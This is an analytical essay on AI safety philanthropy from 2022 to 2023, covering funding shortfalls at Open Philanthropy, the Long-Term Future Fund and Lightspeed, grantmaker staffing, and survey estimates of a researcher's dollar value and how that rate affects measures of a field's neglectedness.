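The 2023 figure looks like a substantial fall from 2022, when the grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI added up to roughly $72 million, although the two totals may not classify every grant in the same way. Three grants account for $38 million of the 2022 total: $14.5 million for alignment projects on deep learning, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $10.7 million to Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy dated all three before the pause. A few grants this large can make funding look much higher in one year than in the next.

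Karnofsky's forecast of flat or rising spending covered all longtermist work over several years, so a lower total for AI in one year does not refute it. Berger wrote that grantmaking for catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet" in 2023, and that the expansion that year had been more in staff than in money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* likewise describes the AI safety teams as limited by staff capacity, not funds.

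The published total may also be too low. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* mentions that the organisation's giving in 2025 included AI safety grants it does not make public, but could not give their total. If the organisation made similar grants in 2023, the true figure was above $46 million.

By March 2024, Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half of their 2022 losses, but it kept the higher bar. Berger planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if staff could find enough projects that met the bar. Published AI safety spending rose to $63.6 million in 2024, still below the 2022 total. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that suited its founders' plan to give away their fortune.

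## Why small grants ran short in 2023 while the largest funder kept spending

For years, grantmakers had complained to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, that they lacked people and projects worth funding. In July 2023 he wrote on LessWrong that "within the past month or two" they had begun to lack money instead (Wentworth 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*). He acknowledged that he was mostly passing on casual conversations. He had heard that a new funder, Lightspeed Grants, had far more promising applicants than it could pay, and that the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford every grant it wanted to make.

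His readers mostly agreed that there was a shortage but said it had started earlier. One had noticed it for at least several months, and another dated it to the collapse of FTX.

The Long-Term Future Fund's scores allow a check on the dates. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund it if the average is above a threshold. In August 2023, two of its staff, Caleb Parikh and Linchuan Zhang (who posts as Linch), reported that the threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. Wentworth's readers seem to have noticed the first rise, which reflected a judgement about the whole field that the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, made by looking at funding gaps across longtermist work. Wentworth seems to have noticed the second, which came when the fund itself was running out of money.

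Linch's example of an affected applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university who had joined a reading group and wanted six to twelve months' pay for a project that a mentor liked but the fund's managers didn't. He thought a typical application of this kind was just above the fund's bar before November 2022 and slightly below it afterwards.

### The grant rounds of 2023

Lightspeed Grants opened on 7 June 2023 with $5 million to give away. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) invited requests of $5,000 to $5 million on a form that should take an hour or two. He told a reader in the comments that he already expected more good applications than he could fund.

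About 600 people and groups applied to Lightspeed. One of them posted details from a rejection email under Wentworth's article. Applicants had asked for about $150 million by default, and about $350 million if Lightspeed gave them the most they could use. The rejected applicant concluded that only about 3 per cent of applications could succeed.

This was too pessimistic. Dividing $5 million by $150 million gives the share of the money requested, and a funder can support a larger share of the applicants by choosing cheaper projects. Lightspeed also ended up with more to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which announced Lightspeed's results with its own because Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both, put Lightspeed's recommendations at $9.62 million. The money went to about 95 recipients, or roughly one applicant in six, although it covered only 6 per cent of the default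 requests.

The $150 million in requests is a poor measure of need. The short application form took little effort to fill in, and the average request was $250,000, about seven times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. One of Wentworth's readers used a rough model to estimate that only $2 million to $3 million of the requests were high quality, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. Lightspeed's evaluators must have found more than the central estimate, since they recommended almost twice the planned budget.

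The Nonlinear Network, which lets people apply to several funders at once, received about 500 applications in its first round. Most of the applicants had not applied to other effective altruist funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund. This suggests demand that the older funds' records would miss, but it is unclear from the number alone how many applications deserved funding.

Established organisations were applying mainly to other rounds, with much larger grants:

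| Funder and period | Money recommended | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, first half of 2023 | $20.7 million | 30 | $690,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, second half of 2023, without Lightspeed | $9.2 million | About 35 | $270,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $9.6 million | About 95 | $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | $9.1 million | 263 | $34,600 |

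The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) includes $3.2 million for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, $3.1 million for the research group FAR AI in two grants, and $1.1 million for Redwood Research. Some of the round's money went outside AI, such as to a reproductive biology laboratory.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) forecast $9 million to $21 million for the second half of the year. The fund's own process came in at the bottom of that range. Some of the money had probably moved to Lightspeed's process rather than been cut. Lightspeed had a similar pool of applicants and decided first, and the fund's evaluators took its awards into account to avoid paying anyone twice.

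Tallinn's giving was growing during the 2023 shortage. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the field's second-largest funder, has given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019, including about $30 million in 2023 alone.

### A gap of $450,000 a month

The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to give away $1 million a month. In an August fundraising appeal, Linch (2023) put its six-month budget at $6.2 million, including $200,000 for running costs. Individual donors were likely to give about $700,000, and Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every dollar they gave. That brought expected income to $2.1 million, leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million.

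Donors responded quickly, and by 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. This would pay for grants of $550,000 a month, leaving the gap of $450,000 a month. In the same update, Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more.

The size of the gap depends on whether the fund aimed to maintain its grantmaking or expand it. Bergal and colleagues had recommended $13.0 million of grants over the previous 16 months, an average of about $810,000 a month. The fund was $260,000 a month short of maintaining that average, and without more money it would have had to cut grants by about a third. The remaining $190,000 of the monthly gap was for growth, which may well have been justified because the applications had improved.

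The managers' account of what extra money would fund is better evidence of a real shortage. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would fund. He and Linch then combined details from real applications into fictional ones to show what grants each budget would add.

| Budget for six months | Lowest score funded | Example of a grant this budget would add |
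|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine-learning doctorate to try a new way of interpreting models |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research area after an earlier training grant had produced little |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present a paper that the managers thought unimportant |

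In August the fund had enough cash and firm promises to cover roughly the first row. Before November 2022 it used the third row's threshold, but it never spent $7.5 million in six months because too few applications scored 2.0 or more. So the fund used to run out of good applications before it ran out of money, but by summer 2023 it was running out of money first. This supports Wentworth's claim much better than the application counts do.

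The managers were asking for donations, so they had a reason to make their unfunded applicants look good. They also said they scored applications precisely only near the funding threshold. But they told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of a better use for the money. Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, was also unsure about the value of anything beyond $2 million, though he thought the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants available in his time as a grantmaker.

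Donors filled Open Philanthropy's match by 21 December. They must have given at least $1.75 million, bringing the total with the match to at least $5.25 million in under five months. By then, some applicants had already been rejected for lack of money. In November, the Long-Term Future Fund published a second list of fictional grants based on the most promising of its recent rejections of this kind. The fund was still asking donors to pay for projects it had narrowly turned down when it published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the third post in the series.

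### Dependence on Open Philanthropy

Estimates of how much of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy vary. The fund put the share at 40 per cent for 2022, while one of Wentworth's readers believed it had historically been about two thirds. EA Funds, which runs the fund, said that most of its money had come from elsewhere. Even at 40 per cent, the fund was only partly independent of the field's largest donor.

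The fund also lacked distance from Open Philanthropy in other ways. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund, and some managers felt they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than Parikh thought necessary. After the Future Fund closed, both organisations wanted small projects to have a visibly separate funder. They agreed that Bergal would step down and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with the two-for-one match, up to $3.5 million over six months.

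The match was potentially generous. If the fund's income in 2022 was close to the $10 million it gave away, Open Philanthropy's 40 per cent share came to about $4 million that year. But under the match, Open Philanthropy paid only if individuals gave first, so each $100,000 drop in donations cost the fund $300,000, including the lost match. Individual donations had been falling, which EA Funds blamed partly on technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

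The Long-Term Future Fund's policy on saving made it even more sensitive to falls in donations. It generally spends what it receives within months, and raises its threshold for grants when donations fall. Its managers thought donors were better placed to invest, and some donors had complained about funds that held on to cash. Open Philanthropy tries to spread its giving over decades, so it can keep making grants after a bad year for its assets. The fund's policy is reasonable, but it means small grants are cut first when donors feel poorer.

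### Too few people to judge grants

Another of Wentworth's readers had asked Open Philanthropy staff about the shortage at a conference. The staff said they had too few people qualified to assess AI safety grants to give money away fast enough. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in September 2023, saying that all its AI teams were understaffed and that she was the only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety.

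McAleese supported this explanation by comparing the AI safety grants that two funders made in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants | 53 | 135 |
| Total | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | About $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

Open Philanthropy spent about 14 times as much through fewer than half as many grants. McAleese inferred that staff time might limit funders more than money does. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because a well-staffed funder that preferred large grants would produce the same figures. But it shows why a staff shortage would hurt small applicants most.

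Suppose that judging an application takes 20 hours, whatever its size, and that a grantmaker has 1,000 hours a year for it. She can judge 50 applications. If she approves half, she gives away about $33 million when the grants are Open Philanthropy's average size, and $950,000 when they are the Long-Term Future Fund's. Open Philanthropy would have needed more than 1,800 grants of the Fund's average size to spend its $70 million.

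A $1.3 million grant presumably gets more than 20 hours of attention, but probably not 34 times as much as a $38,000 grant. Applicants for large grants are often organisations with published research, accounts and earlier grants that the funder already understands. An unknown individual may have none of these, so the funder has to find a referee or an expert. McAleese thought it might be easier for Redwood Research to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for an individual to get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

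The smaller fund was short of staff too. It had about five managers at a time, most with other jobs, and received about 1,000 applications a year, or 200 per manager. Bergal and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days. EA Funds had one full-time employee, and said good managers were hard to hire because few people had grantmaking experience and those who did had other valuable work. Some candidates also feared that a link with effective altruism would harm their careers.

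Money and staff can limit a funder's grants at the same time. Open Philanthropy's expected wealth determined which grants it considered worth making, and its staff determined how many of those it found and approved in a given year. In 2023 a small project could go unfunded for either reason. One reader objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar after FTX failed, which is what a funder does when money is limited. That objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of staff.

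If staff time was the main problem, Open Philanthropy could easily have given the Long-Term Future Fund several million dollars in one decision and let the fund's managers choose a hundred recipients. McAleese suggested that the fund just ask for more. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that the matching money would otherwise have gone to its own longtermist grants, and that it wanted to reserve its support for the projects it thought best. This suggests Open Philanthropy saw a real downside to giving more, though its wish for separation from the fund also mattered.

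Funders could also have judged applications less carefully. Wentworth's readers argued about this when one suggested asking governments for money. Wentworth would have preferred no funding to public funding. Politicians who cannot recognise good alignment research have to rely on the field's supposed experts, and he expected that a large influx of money would fill the field with weak researchers who would then become those experts. Alignment has no equivalent of the clinical trials that expose failures in cancer research.

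His main critic replied that existing grantmakers mostly relied on superficial signs too, so spreading the money more evenly might not be much worse. He also credited publicly funded permanent posts with much of France's success in mathematics. If he was right about how grantmakers worked, careful assessment took scarce staff time and brought little benefit. Neither side had data on how well grantmakers' choices turned out, and EA Funds was only then arranging for outsiders to evaluate its past grants.

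### Separating the causes

Three changes happened close together: some money vanished, more people applied, and funders had too few staff. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Cause | What it should produce | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Less money | Funders reject applications that they have already judged good enough by the previous year's standard | The Long-Term Future Fund did this |
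| More applicants | More applications pass the old standard, even if total funding is steady | The fund reported more and better applications |
| Too few evaluators | Applications wait, money stays unspent, and new staff lead to more grants | Open Philanthropy's staff described this |

AI safety funding fell in 2023. Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants were about $26 million lower than in 2022, and the Future Fund's $32 million disappeared. Even if all $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 had been new, it would have replaced little more than half of the combined loss. Multi-year grants and unpaid FTX awards make the comparison rough. The loss was especially large for small applicants, because the Future Fund had made 75 AI awards through its regrantors and open call in under four months, compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's 135 in all of 2022.

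More applicants could have caused a shortage even if funding had not fallen. One of Wentworth's readers estimated that AI safety funding had been flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, there would be 69 per cent more researchers after two years and 41 per cent less money for each.

The reasons the new people came are less clear. One reader thought many had started projects because of FTX's low bar for funding and then had to look for another funder. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 also drew people in. A former Amazon employee cited both the release and layoffs at the company as reasons for moving into AI safety, and someone who had left Waymo gave a similar account. The weak market for software engineers may also have added applicants. Funders could have measured these effects by asking applicants when and why they had entered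 the field.

Separating the causes would require every funder's scores on a constant scale, the number of applications waiting at the end of each month, and the budget left unspent. No funder published all three, but the Long-Term Future Fund provides a partial test from the autumn of 2023. With its extra donations, and before any large increase in staff, it could afford everything in its $1 million tier and about half of what the $5 million tier added, so money was clearly the tighter limit there. Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants rose in 2024 after it hired more staff, which fits a shortage of evaluators, but its assets had also partly recovered.

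### Who went short

People early in their careers were in the worst position. The summer 2023 programme of SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had 460 applicants for about 60 places. Many participants then asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue their research. Habryka considered these applications urgent and better than usual, and said a lack of money was holding up grants. Funders had helped pay for the training but now couldn't afford to support the research that followed. Wentworth concluded that grants for recruiting and training beginners made much less sense than before.

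New organisations did better if an evaluator already knew and liked them. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal and $402,000 for Palisade Research, both small AI safety groups. For this reason, one reader suggested dividing applicants by whether grantmakers knew them, rather than into individuals and organisations as McAleese had done, and McAleese agreed that this was better. Another reader pointed out that people usually need money before they can form an organisation, so a shortage of small grants would eventually mean fewer organisations.

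People at established groups also said their organisations were short of money. A member of FAR AI wrote that it could definitely use more, and that the case for donating to it instead of working there was getting stronger. Someone from the Center for AI Safety said a lack of funding was constraining the center, although Open Philanthropy had granted it $4.0 million in April. These organisations could have grown faster with more money, but they could also economise. The FAR AI member suggested negotiating cloud computing prices, giving up private offices, and moving cash into funds that paid about 5 per cent. On $2 million of reserves, that would earn $100,000 a year, enough for two or three average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

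Some of the money on offer also went unspent. One of Wentworth's readers had heard that wealthy people were offering money to a few AI safety professors who had no good way to spend it. The professors probably had no time to supervise more students, and university rules made it hard to pass the money to independent researchers.

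## What a researcher was worth in dollars before, during and after the episode

If money for AI safety became scarcer between 2021 and 2023, the dollar value of one more researcher should have fallen. One test is to ask leaders of organisations how they would trade donations against staff, then ask them again a few years later. Leaders answered such questions in 2017 and 2018, and Todd gave his own figures in July 2021. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for 2023, so the evidence for the end of the episode is less direct.

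### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, most of them senior staff at organisations such as GiveWell, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. It asked them to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would have needed to receive to be indifferent about nobody being able to employ that person for another three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. The averages were higher, at $7.6 million and $1.2 million, because a few people gave very large figures. Leaving out a single answer cut the senior average to $3.6 million.

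A year later, 37 people took part in the survey behind 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The median amount in donations that respondents would have given up to keep a hire for three years rose to $3 million for senior hires and $450,000 for junior ones. Of the 27 people who answered for senior hires, nine put the figure at $10 million or more. The senior roles were typically directors of operations, directors of research and chief executives. The junior ones included research assistants, event organisers and web developers.

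The senior median tripled from 2017 to 2018, while the senior average fell by about a tenth. 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, which is fair only for the average. A change in the question's wording may explain part of the median's rise. In 2017 the leaders imagined that a person had not been available to hire, while in 2018 they imagined that an existing employee had to stop working. Losing an employee also disrupts the team and requires a search for a replacement, so the 2018 wording should produce higher answers.

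Whatever its cause, the jump makes it harder to use these surveys to track the exchange rate between dollars and hires. Todd thought the number of people was catching up with the money in those years, which should have lowered the dollar value of a hire.

Neither question was specifically about AI safety. The closest figure comes from another question in 2018, about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add to the community someone who could get a technical AI safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million. The median for an AI strategy researcher was $1.43 million.

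These values cover a whole career, and the value of a single year depends on how much weight later years get. If a researcher works for 20 years and every year counts equally, $2.5 million comes to $125,000 a year. But the median leader would have traded one good hire now for two of the same quality two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41 per cent a year. At that rate, a career is worth $2.5 million today only if each of the 20 years is worth about $730,000 at the time of the work. At the 16 per cent rate that the median leader applied to donations, the figure is about $360,000.

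At a discount rate of 41 per cent, a person who arrives next year is worth 71 per cent of a person today, and at 16 per cent, a dollar next year is worth 86 per cent of a dollar today. Taken literally, these rates mean that the leaders of 2018 expected the number of dollars a person was worth to fall by about 18 per cent a year. Few of them had probably worked this out, and 80,000 Hours warned its readers not to rely on either rate.

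### Todd's figures for 2021, and the surveys without a dollar question

In July 2021 Todd thought another donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be as valuable as one more person well suited to a leadership role in research, management or grantmaking. For a supporting role, such as research assistant or operations specialist, he put the figure at $400,000 to $4 million a year. He added that these estimates depended hugely on the person and the circumstances.

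He also valued a 10 per cent chance of becoming a leader at $300,000 to $2 million a year. The top of that range implies that he thought some leaders were worth $20 million a year.

| Date | Who answered | What they valued | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 24 leaders | A senior hire for three years | $500,000 | $1 million | $19 million |
| August 2017 | 23 leaders | A junior hire for three years | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
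| June 2018 | 27 leaders | A senior hire for three years | $380,000 | $3 million | $20 million |
| June 2018 | 26 leaders | A junior hire for three years | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million |
| June 2018 | 18 leaders | A technical AI safety researcher for a career | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $8.2 million |
| July 2021 | Todd | A leader for one year | Over $3 million | None given | Often over $10 million |
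| July 2021 | Todd | A supporting role for one year | $400,000 | None given | $4 million |

For the surveys, the low and high columns give the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a fifth of the answers were more extreme still.

Dividing the 2018 medians by three gives $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 for a junior one. Todd's lowest figures for 2021 are about three times as high for both. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Todd was one person thinking of people who suited the scarcest roles, while the surveys concerned typical recent hires. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the exchange rate tripled as the FTX fortune appeared. Todd's own account is better evidence of the direction of change. He wrote for 80,000 Hours that he had considered these roles among the most needed since 2015, and that the larger overhang now made them even more valuable.

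The value also depended on who counted as a researcher. Within a single month, Todd, who was well informed, gave figures for a year of labour that ranged from $50,000 to more than $10 million. The lowest were the $50,000 to $500,000 he assumed for an average member.

The organisers surveyed attendees at every leaders' meeting, according to the EA Forum entry on the event, but published only some of the results. The 2019 results include ratings of how far money and talent limited each organisation, which had hardly changed since 2018. The August 2023 results, from 41 people, cover how the movement should divide its resources, what people had learned from FTX, and how effective altruism and AI safety should relate to each other. Neither set gives a dollar value for a hire. Leaders may have given unpublished values between 2020 and 2022, but the published results stop before the boom and resume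 only after the crash.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* put the average cost of leaving a role unfilled at $272,222 for a junior role and $1.45 million for a senior one. These averages are lower than the earlier ones, but they are not evidence that the value of a hire fell, because the question had changed.

### How far to trust the answers

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* revisited the charity's surveys and argued that values of several million dollars for one employee are at least possible, though they look absurd at first. GiveWell, for example, then had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities. If one new employee made its recommendations 3 per cent better, the improvement would be worth $9 million over three years. Subtracting $300,000 for salary and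 $3 million for managers' time, both generous allowances, leaves $5.7 million.

But the leaders did not do calculations like this. Most of them apparently answered after a couple of minutes' thought. In 2017 many people answered one of the harder questions with 1/x when they meant x. In 2018 some may have remembered the previous year's results and given similar numbers.

The questions were also hypothetical. A director who says she would refuse $3 million to keep her head of research might take the money if someone actually offered it. In two minutes, it is much easier to picture losing a colleague than to imagine how the team would adjust, or all the things $3 million could pay for. Leaders may also have wanted to believe that their staff, and therefore their organisations, were doing important work.

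80,000 Hours mentioned some errors that would make the answers too low. People may have felt uncomfortable giving a figure that made donations look pointless, and they may have forgotten that a junior employee can become a manager and hire others. But it thought that, overall, errors had probably made the answers too high.

Easy fundraising is a different problem, because it can produce a very high figure even if the leader answers accurately. Suppose a director can raise another $1 million with two weeks of work. A gift of $1 million then saves her only two weeks, so she would rather keep a fairly ordinary employee. Her answer would depend on how little she needed the money and hardly at all on how good the employee was. A donor who could give the same $1 million to a poorer organisation should not use her figure.

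Her answer could also fall sharply if fundraising became difficult, even if the employee and the research stayed the same. In a downturn, leaders used to raising money easily might therefore cut their valuations by more than the change in money's value to the whole field would justify.

The 2018 question about AI safety researchers avoided this by asking what Open Philanthropy should pay, but it didn't specify what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some respondents may have assumed it would cut longtermist grants that year, while others may have thought of its last and least valuable dollar, which might go to global health thirty years later. Respondents who agreed entirely about the researcher could therefore give very different figures.

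An employee's value also includes the cost of replacing them, which covers advertising, testing candidates and training the new hire. 80,000 Hours gives the hypothetical example of a hiring process that takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000. Each current employee is then worth $100,000 more to the employer than an equally good person who has not yet applied. Open Philanthropy found in 2018 that, even after a long application process, it usually needed an in-person trial of about two months to tell which candidates would make good research analysts. This part of the value is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to retrain as a researcher, because an employer would still have to pay the cost of finding them.

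The figures also mix up average and marginal hires. In another example from the same article, three candidates produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, an average of $20,000. But an employer surveyed about the best of them would answer $50,000, and a fourth, weaker hire would have a negative value. Multiplying a value for recent hires by the number of people in a field can therefore overstate the value of the field's labour several times over.

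Two other results from 2017 suggest a milder shortage of people than the dollar values do. Eighteen leaders estimated how much more good their organisations would do with twice the funding, and with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. The other result is one leader's guess that raising salaries by 50 per cent would increase hiring by about 10 per cent and total costs by about 30 per cent. For an organisation that spends $1 million a year and would otherwise hire ten people, that is $300,000 for an eleventh. More leaders should have been willing to try this if they really valued a senior hire at $1 million or more. Several said that fairness to existing staff held them back, or that suitable people didn't exist at any salary.

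80,000 Hours concluded that leaders did think recent hires were very valuable, plausibly more so than donations of $100,000 a year or more to the same organisation, but that nobody should base a decision on the precise numbers. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the employer either a new applicant, as far ahead of the next-best one as the last hire had seemed to be, or a sum of money for any organisations the employer names. Because the employer can give the money away, easy fundraising at their own organisation no longer distorts the answer. The answer also includes the value of whatever the new person goes on to do elsewhere.

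### What people said in 2023

The most direct evidence for a lower rate in 2023 is a FAR AI member's comment on Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The commenter would still rather hire a person above FAR's bar than have them earn money and donate it to FAR, but wrote that "the math is getting a lot closer than it used to be". The commenter thought that people with excellent earning potential who were not especially suited to AI safety might now do more good as donors.

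The comment is specifically about AI safety and comes from someone who was making the trade. But it gives no amounts, and FAR wanted donations at the time. The comment's only new claim is that the gap had narrowed. The exception for high earners dates back to at least 2018, when 80,000 Hours excluded people with "outstanding earning ability" from its claim that staff probably did much more good in their jobs than by donating.

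Wentworth drew a similar conclusion, more cautiously. He thought earning to give might become useful again, but that anyone who committed to it would be betting on the shortage of money lasting. He also suggested that applicants could improve their chances by asking for less, although grantmakers had told him for years that most people asked for too little. A grantmaker with money left over gains little from smaller requests, but one who is turning away good applicants can fund five researchers at $80,000 each for the price of four at $100,000.

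On 12 May 2023, 80,000 Hours changed its career advice and recommended founding new projects less strongly. This is consistent with a lower dollar value for founders, who were among the people Todd had valued at over $3 million a year.

The change on earning to give is harder to interpret. In July 2021 Todd had written that the growth in funding made earning to give less valuable at the margin. He encouraged people early in their careers to consider other options very seriously, and people already earning to give to think about switching. 80,000 Hours later put a notice of the May 2023 update directly above this passage, which may mean that it considered the old balance between money and people out of date. But in the same passage Todd had called the success of FTX "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give. 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried on its website as a positive example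 of that path and now said it regretted this, so it would have needed a notice there even if the value of a dollar had not changed.

### Did anyone observe the rate fall?

The fall in a researcher's dollar value between 2021 and 2023 is an inference, based mostly on what funders said about their funding bars. Observing it would require asking the same question in both years, preferably of the same people. The public record has only surveys from before the boom, one man's judgement near its peak, and a few remarks without numbers after the crash.

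Todd and Berger both thought the value of an extra dollar had roughly doubled after FTX failed. If a researcher's work was as useful as before, its value in dollars had therefore roughly halved, for example from $1 million a year to $500,000. Measured from Todd's low point for the longtermist bar, the value of a dollar had tripled, which would reduce the $1 million to about $330,000.

The assumption that a researcher's work was as useful as before is doubtful, because a new researcher is more likely to displace someone else when money is scarce. This would lower the rate for an ordinary new researcher further than the bars suggest. The effect is smaller for an exceptional researcher, who displaces nobody nearly as good.

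The rate likely fell substantially, probably by half or more for people near the funding threshold. Theory predicts a fall, and the people closest to hiring and grantmaking described one, but the estimate of its size is mostly guesswork.

Repeating the old survey might not have settled the matter. In 2018 the 90th percentile answer for senior hires was more than 50 times the 10th. If answers follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the medians of two separate groups of 27 people could easily differ by a factor of up to 2.8 by chance, so a repeat survey would not reliably detect a halving of the rate. Asking the same people twice would be much more informative, because each person's tendency to give high or low figures would largely cancel out.

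### Adding money and researchers together

Suppose that $100 million and 300 researcher-years go into a field in one year. The exchange rate turns them into a single total, in either unit:

total in dollars = money + rate × researcher-years

total in researcher-years = researcher-years + money / rate

At $1 million per researcher-year, the labour is worth $300 million and the total is $400 million, or 400 researcher-years. At $300,000, the labour is worth $90 million and the total falls to $190 million. But the total in researcher-years rises to 633, because the money is now worth 333 researcher-years instead of 100.

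| Value of one researcher-year | Total in dollars | Total in researcher-years | Labour's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $145 million | 967 | 31 per cent |
| $300,000 | $190 million | 633 | 47 per cent |
| $1 million | $400 million | 400 | 75 per cent |
| $3 million | $1,000 million | 333 | 90 per cent |
| $10 million | $3,100 million | 310 | 97 per cent |

The first row uses the yearly value of a junior hire from the 2018 median, the third uses that of a senior hire, and the last two use Todd's figures for leaders. The people and the money are the same in every row, but when the rate falls from $1 million to $300,000, the field's measured size shrinks by 53 per cent in dollars and grows by 58 per cent in researcher-years.

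These totals may also count some resources twice, because part of the $100 million probably pays the researchers. At $200,000 per researcher, including overheads, employing all 300 would cost $60 million and leave $40 million for other things. The total would then be $340 million at the higher rate and $130 million at the lower one. In researcher-years, it would rise from 340 to 433. Without the double counting, the total still falls in dollars and rises in researcher-years, but the fall is steeper and the rise is smaller.

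The problem matters most when people estimate how neglected a field is, meaning how few resources it already has. An extra contribution usually does more good in a neglected field, and with logarithmic returns its value is proportional to the percentage it adds to the total. In the original example, an extra $1 million and an extra researcher-year each add 0.25 per cent at the higher rate. At the lower rate, the $1 million adds 0.53 per cent and the researcher-year adds 0.16 per cent. A donor would conclude that the field had become about twice as neglected, while a researcher would conclude that it had become less neglected. Both would be right about their own contributions, because money had become scarcer relative to people.

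Neither total measures how much the field has grown, because both also change with the rate. Suppose that over two years the money falls from $100 million to $80 million, the researcher-years rise from 300 to 400, and the rate falls from $1 million to $300,000 per researcher-year. The total then halves in dollars, from $400 million to $200 million, but rises by two thirds in researcher-years, from 400 to 667. With the same rate for both dates, the field grew by 20 per cent at $1 million and by about 5 per cent at $300,000, whichever unit the total is in.

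Keeping the rate constant doesn't help with comparisons between fields, because the choice of rate can decide which field looks more neglected. Suppose a second field has $250 million and hardly any specialist researchers. At $1 million per researcher-year, the first field has $400 million of resources, so the second looks more neglected. At $300,000, the first has $190 million and looks more neglected instead. Someone who compared the two fields in 2021 and kept the same rate in 2023 could therefore direct a donor to the wrong field, even if they knew exactly how much money and how many people each had.

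## How fast money, researchers and grantmakers each adjust

The dollar value of a researcher can fall by half in about two years because funding can change much faster than the number of researchers. A change in share prices can double or halve a donor's wealth while the number of people able to do AI safety research stays almost the same. For a while, nearly all of the adjustment then happens in how much money a researcher is worth.

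### Lead times

Anthropic's stock market listing gives a recent measure of how fast wealth can move. Its shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, gives the closing price on 24 November as $81.91. That is a fall of 27 per cent in four trading days. Funders and researchers take longer to adjust:

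| What changes | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A donor's wealth on paper | Four trading days | Anthropic's shares, November 2026 |
| A decision on a small grant | 72 hours to about a month | Future Fund regrants in 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund's median of 29 days |
| A large funder's bar | About seven weeks | Open Philanthropy's pause after FTX failed |
| The size of a grantmaking team | About a year to triple | Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, 2025 |
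| A beginner's first training | Nine weeks | The ML Safety Scholars Program, summer 2022 |
| The number of researchers | 2.6 years to double | Growth of 30 per cent a year, as one of Wentworth's readers estimated |

The last row is the least reliable because it rests on one person's estimate. Counting people in effective altruism as a whole is at least as hard. In mid-2020 Todd made about six estimates of the annual growth in its committed membership, ranging from zero to 30 per cent.

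After that first training, a doctorate usually takes three to six years, and leading a research group takes further experience. 80,000 Hours put the average age in the movement at 29 in 2021. It also noted that most people are most productive between about 40 and 60, though most of the improvement comes by their early thirties. A donor who becomes rich this year can therefore hire experienced leaders only from people who started long ago, and often only by hiring them away from someone else.

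If the number of people grew by 15 per cent a year, the rate Todd used in 2021, and the money stayed constant, the money per person would take five years to halve. The market losses and the FTX bankruptcy cut the movement's capital by more than half in 16 months.

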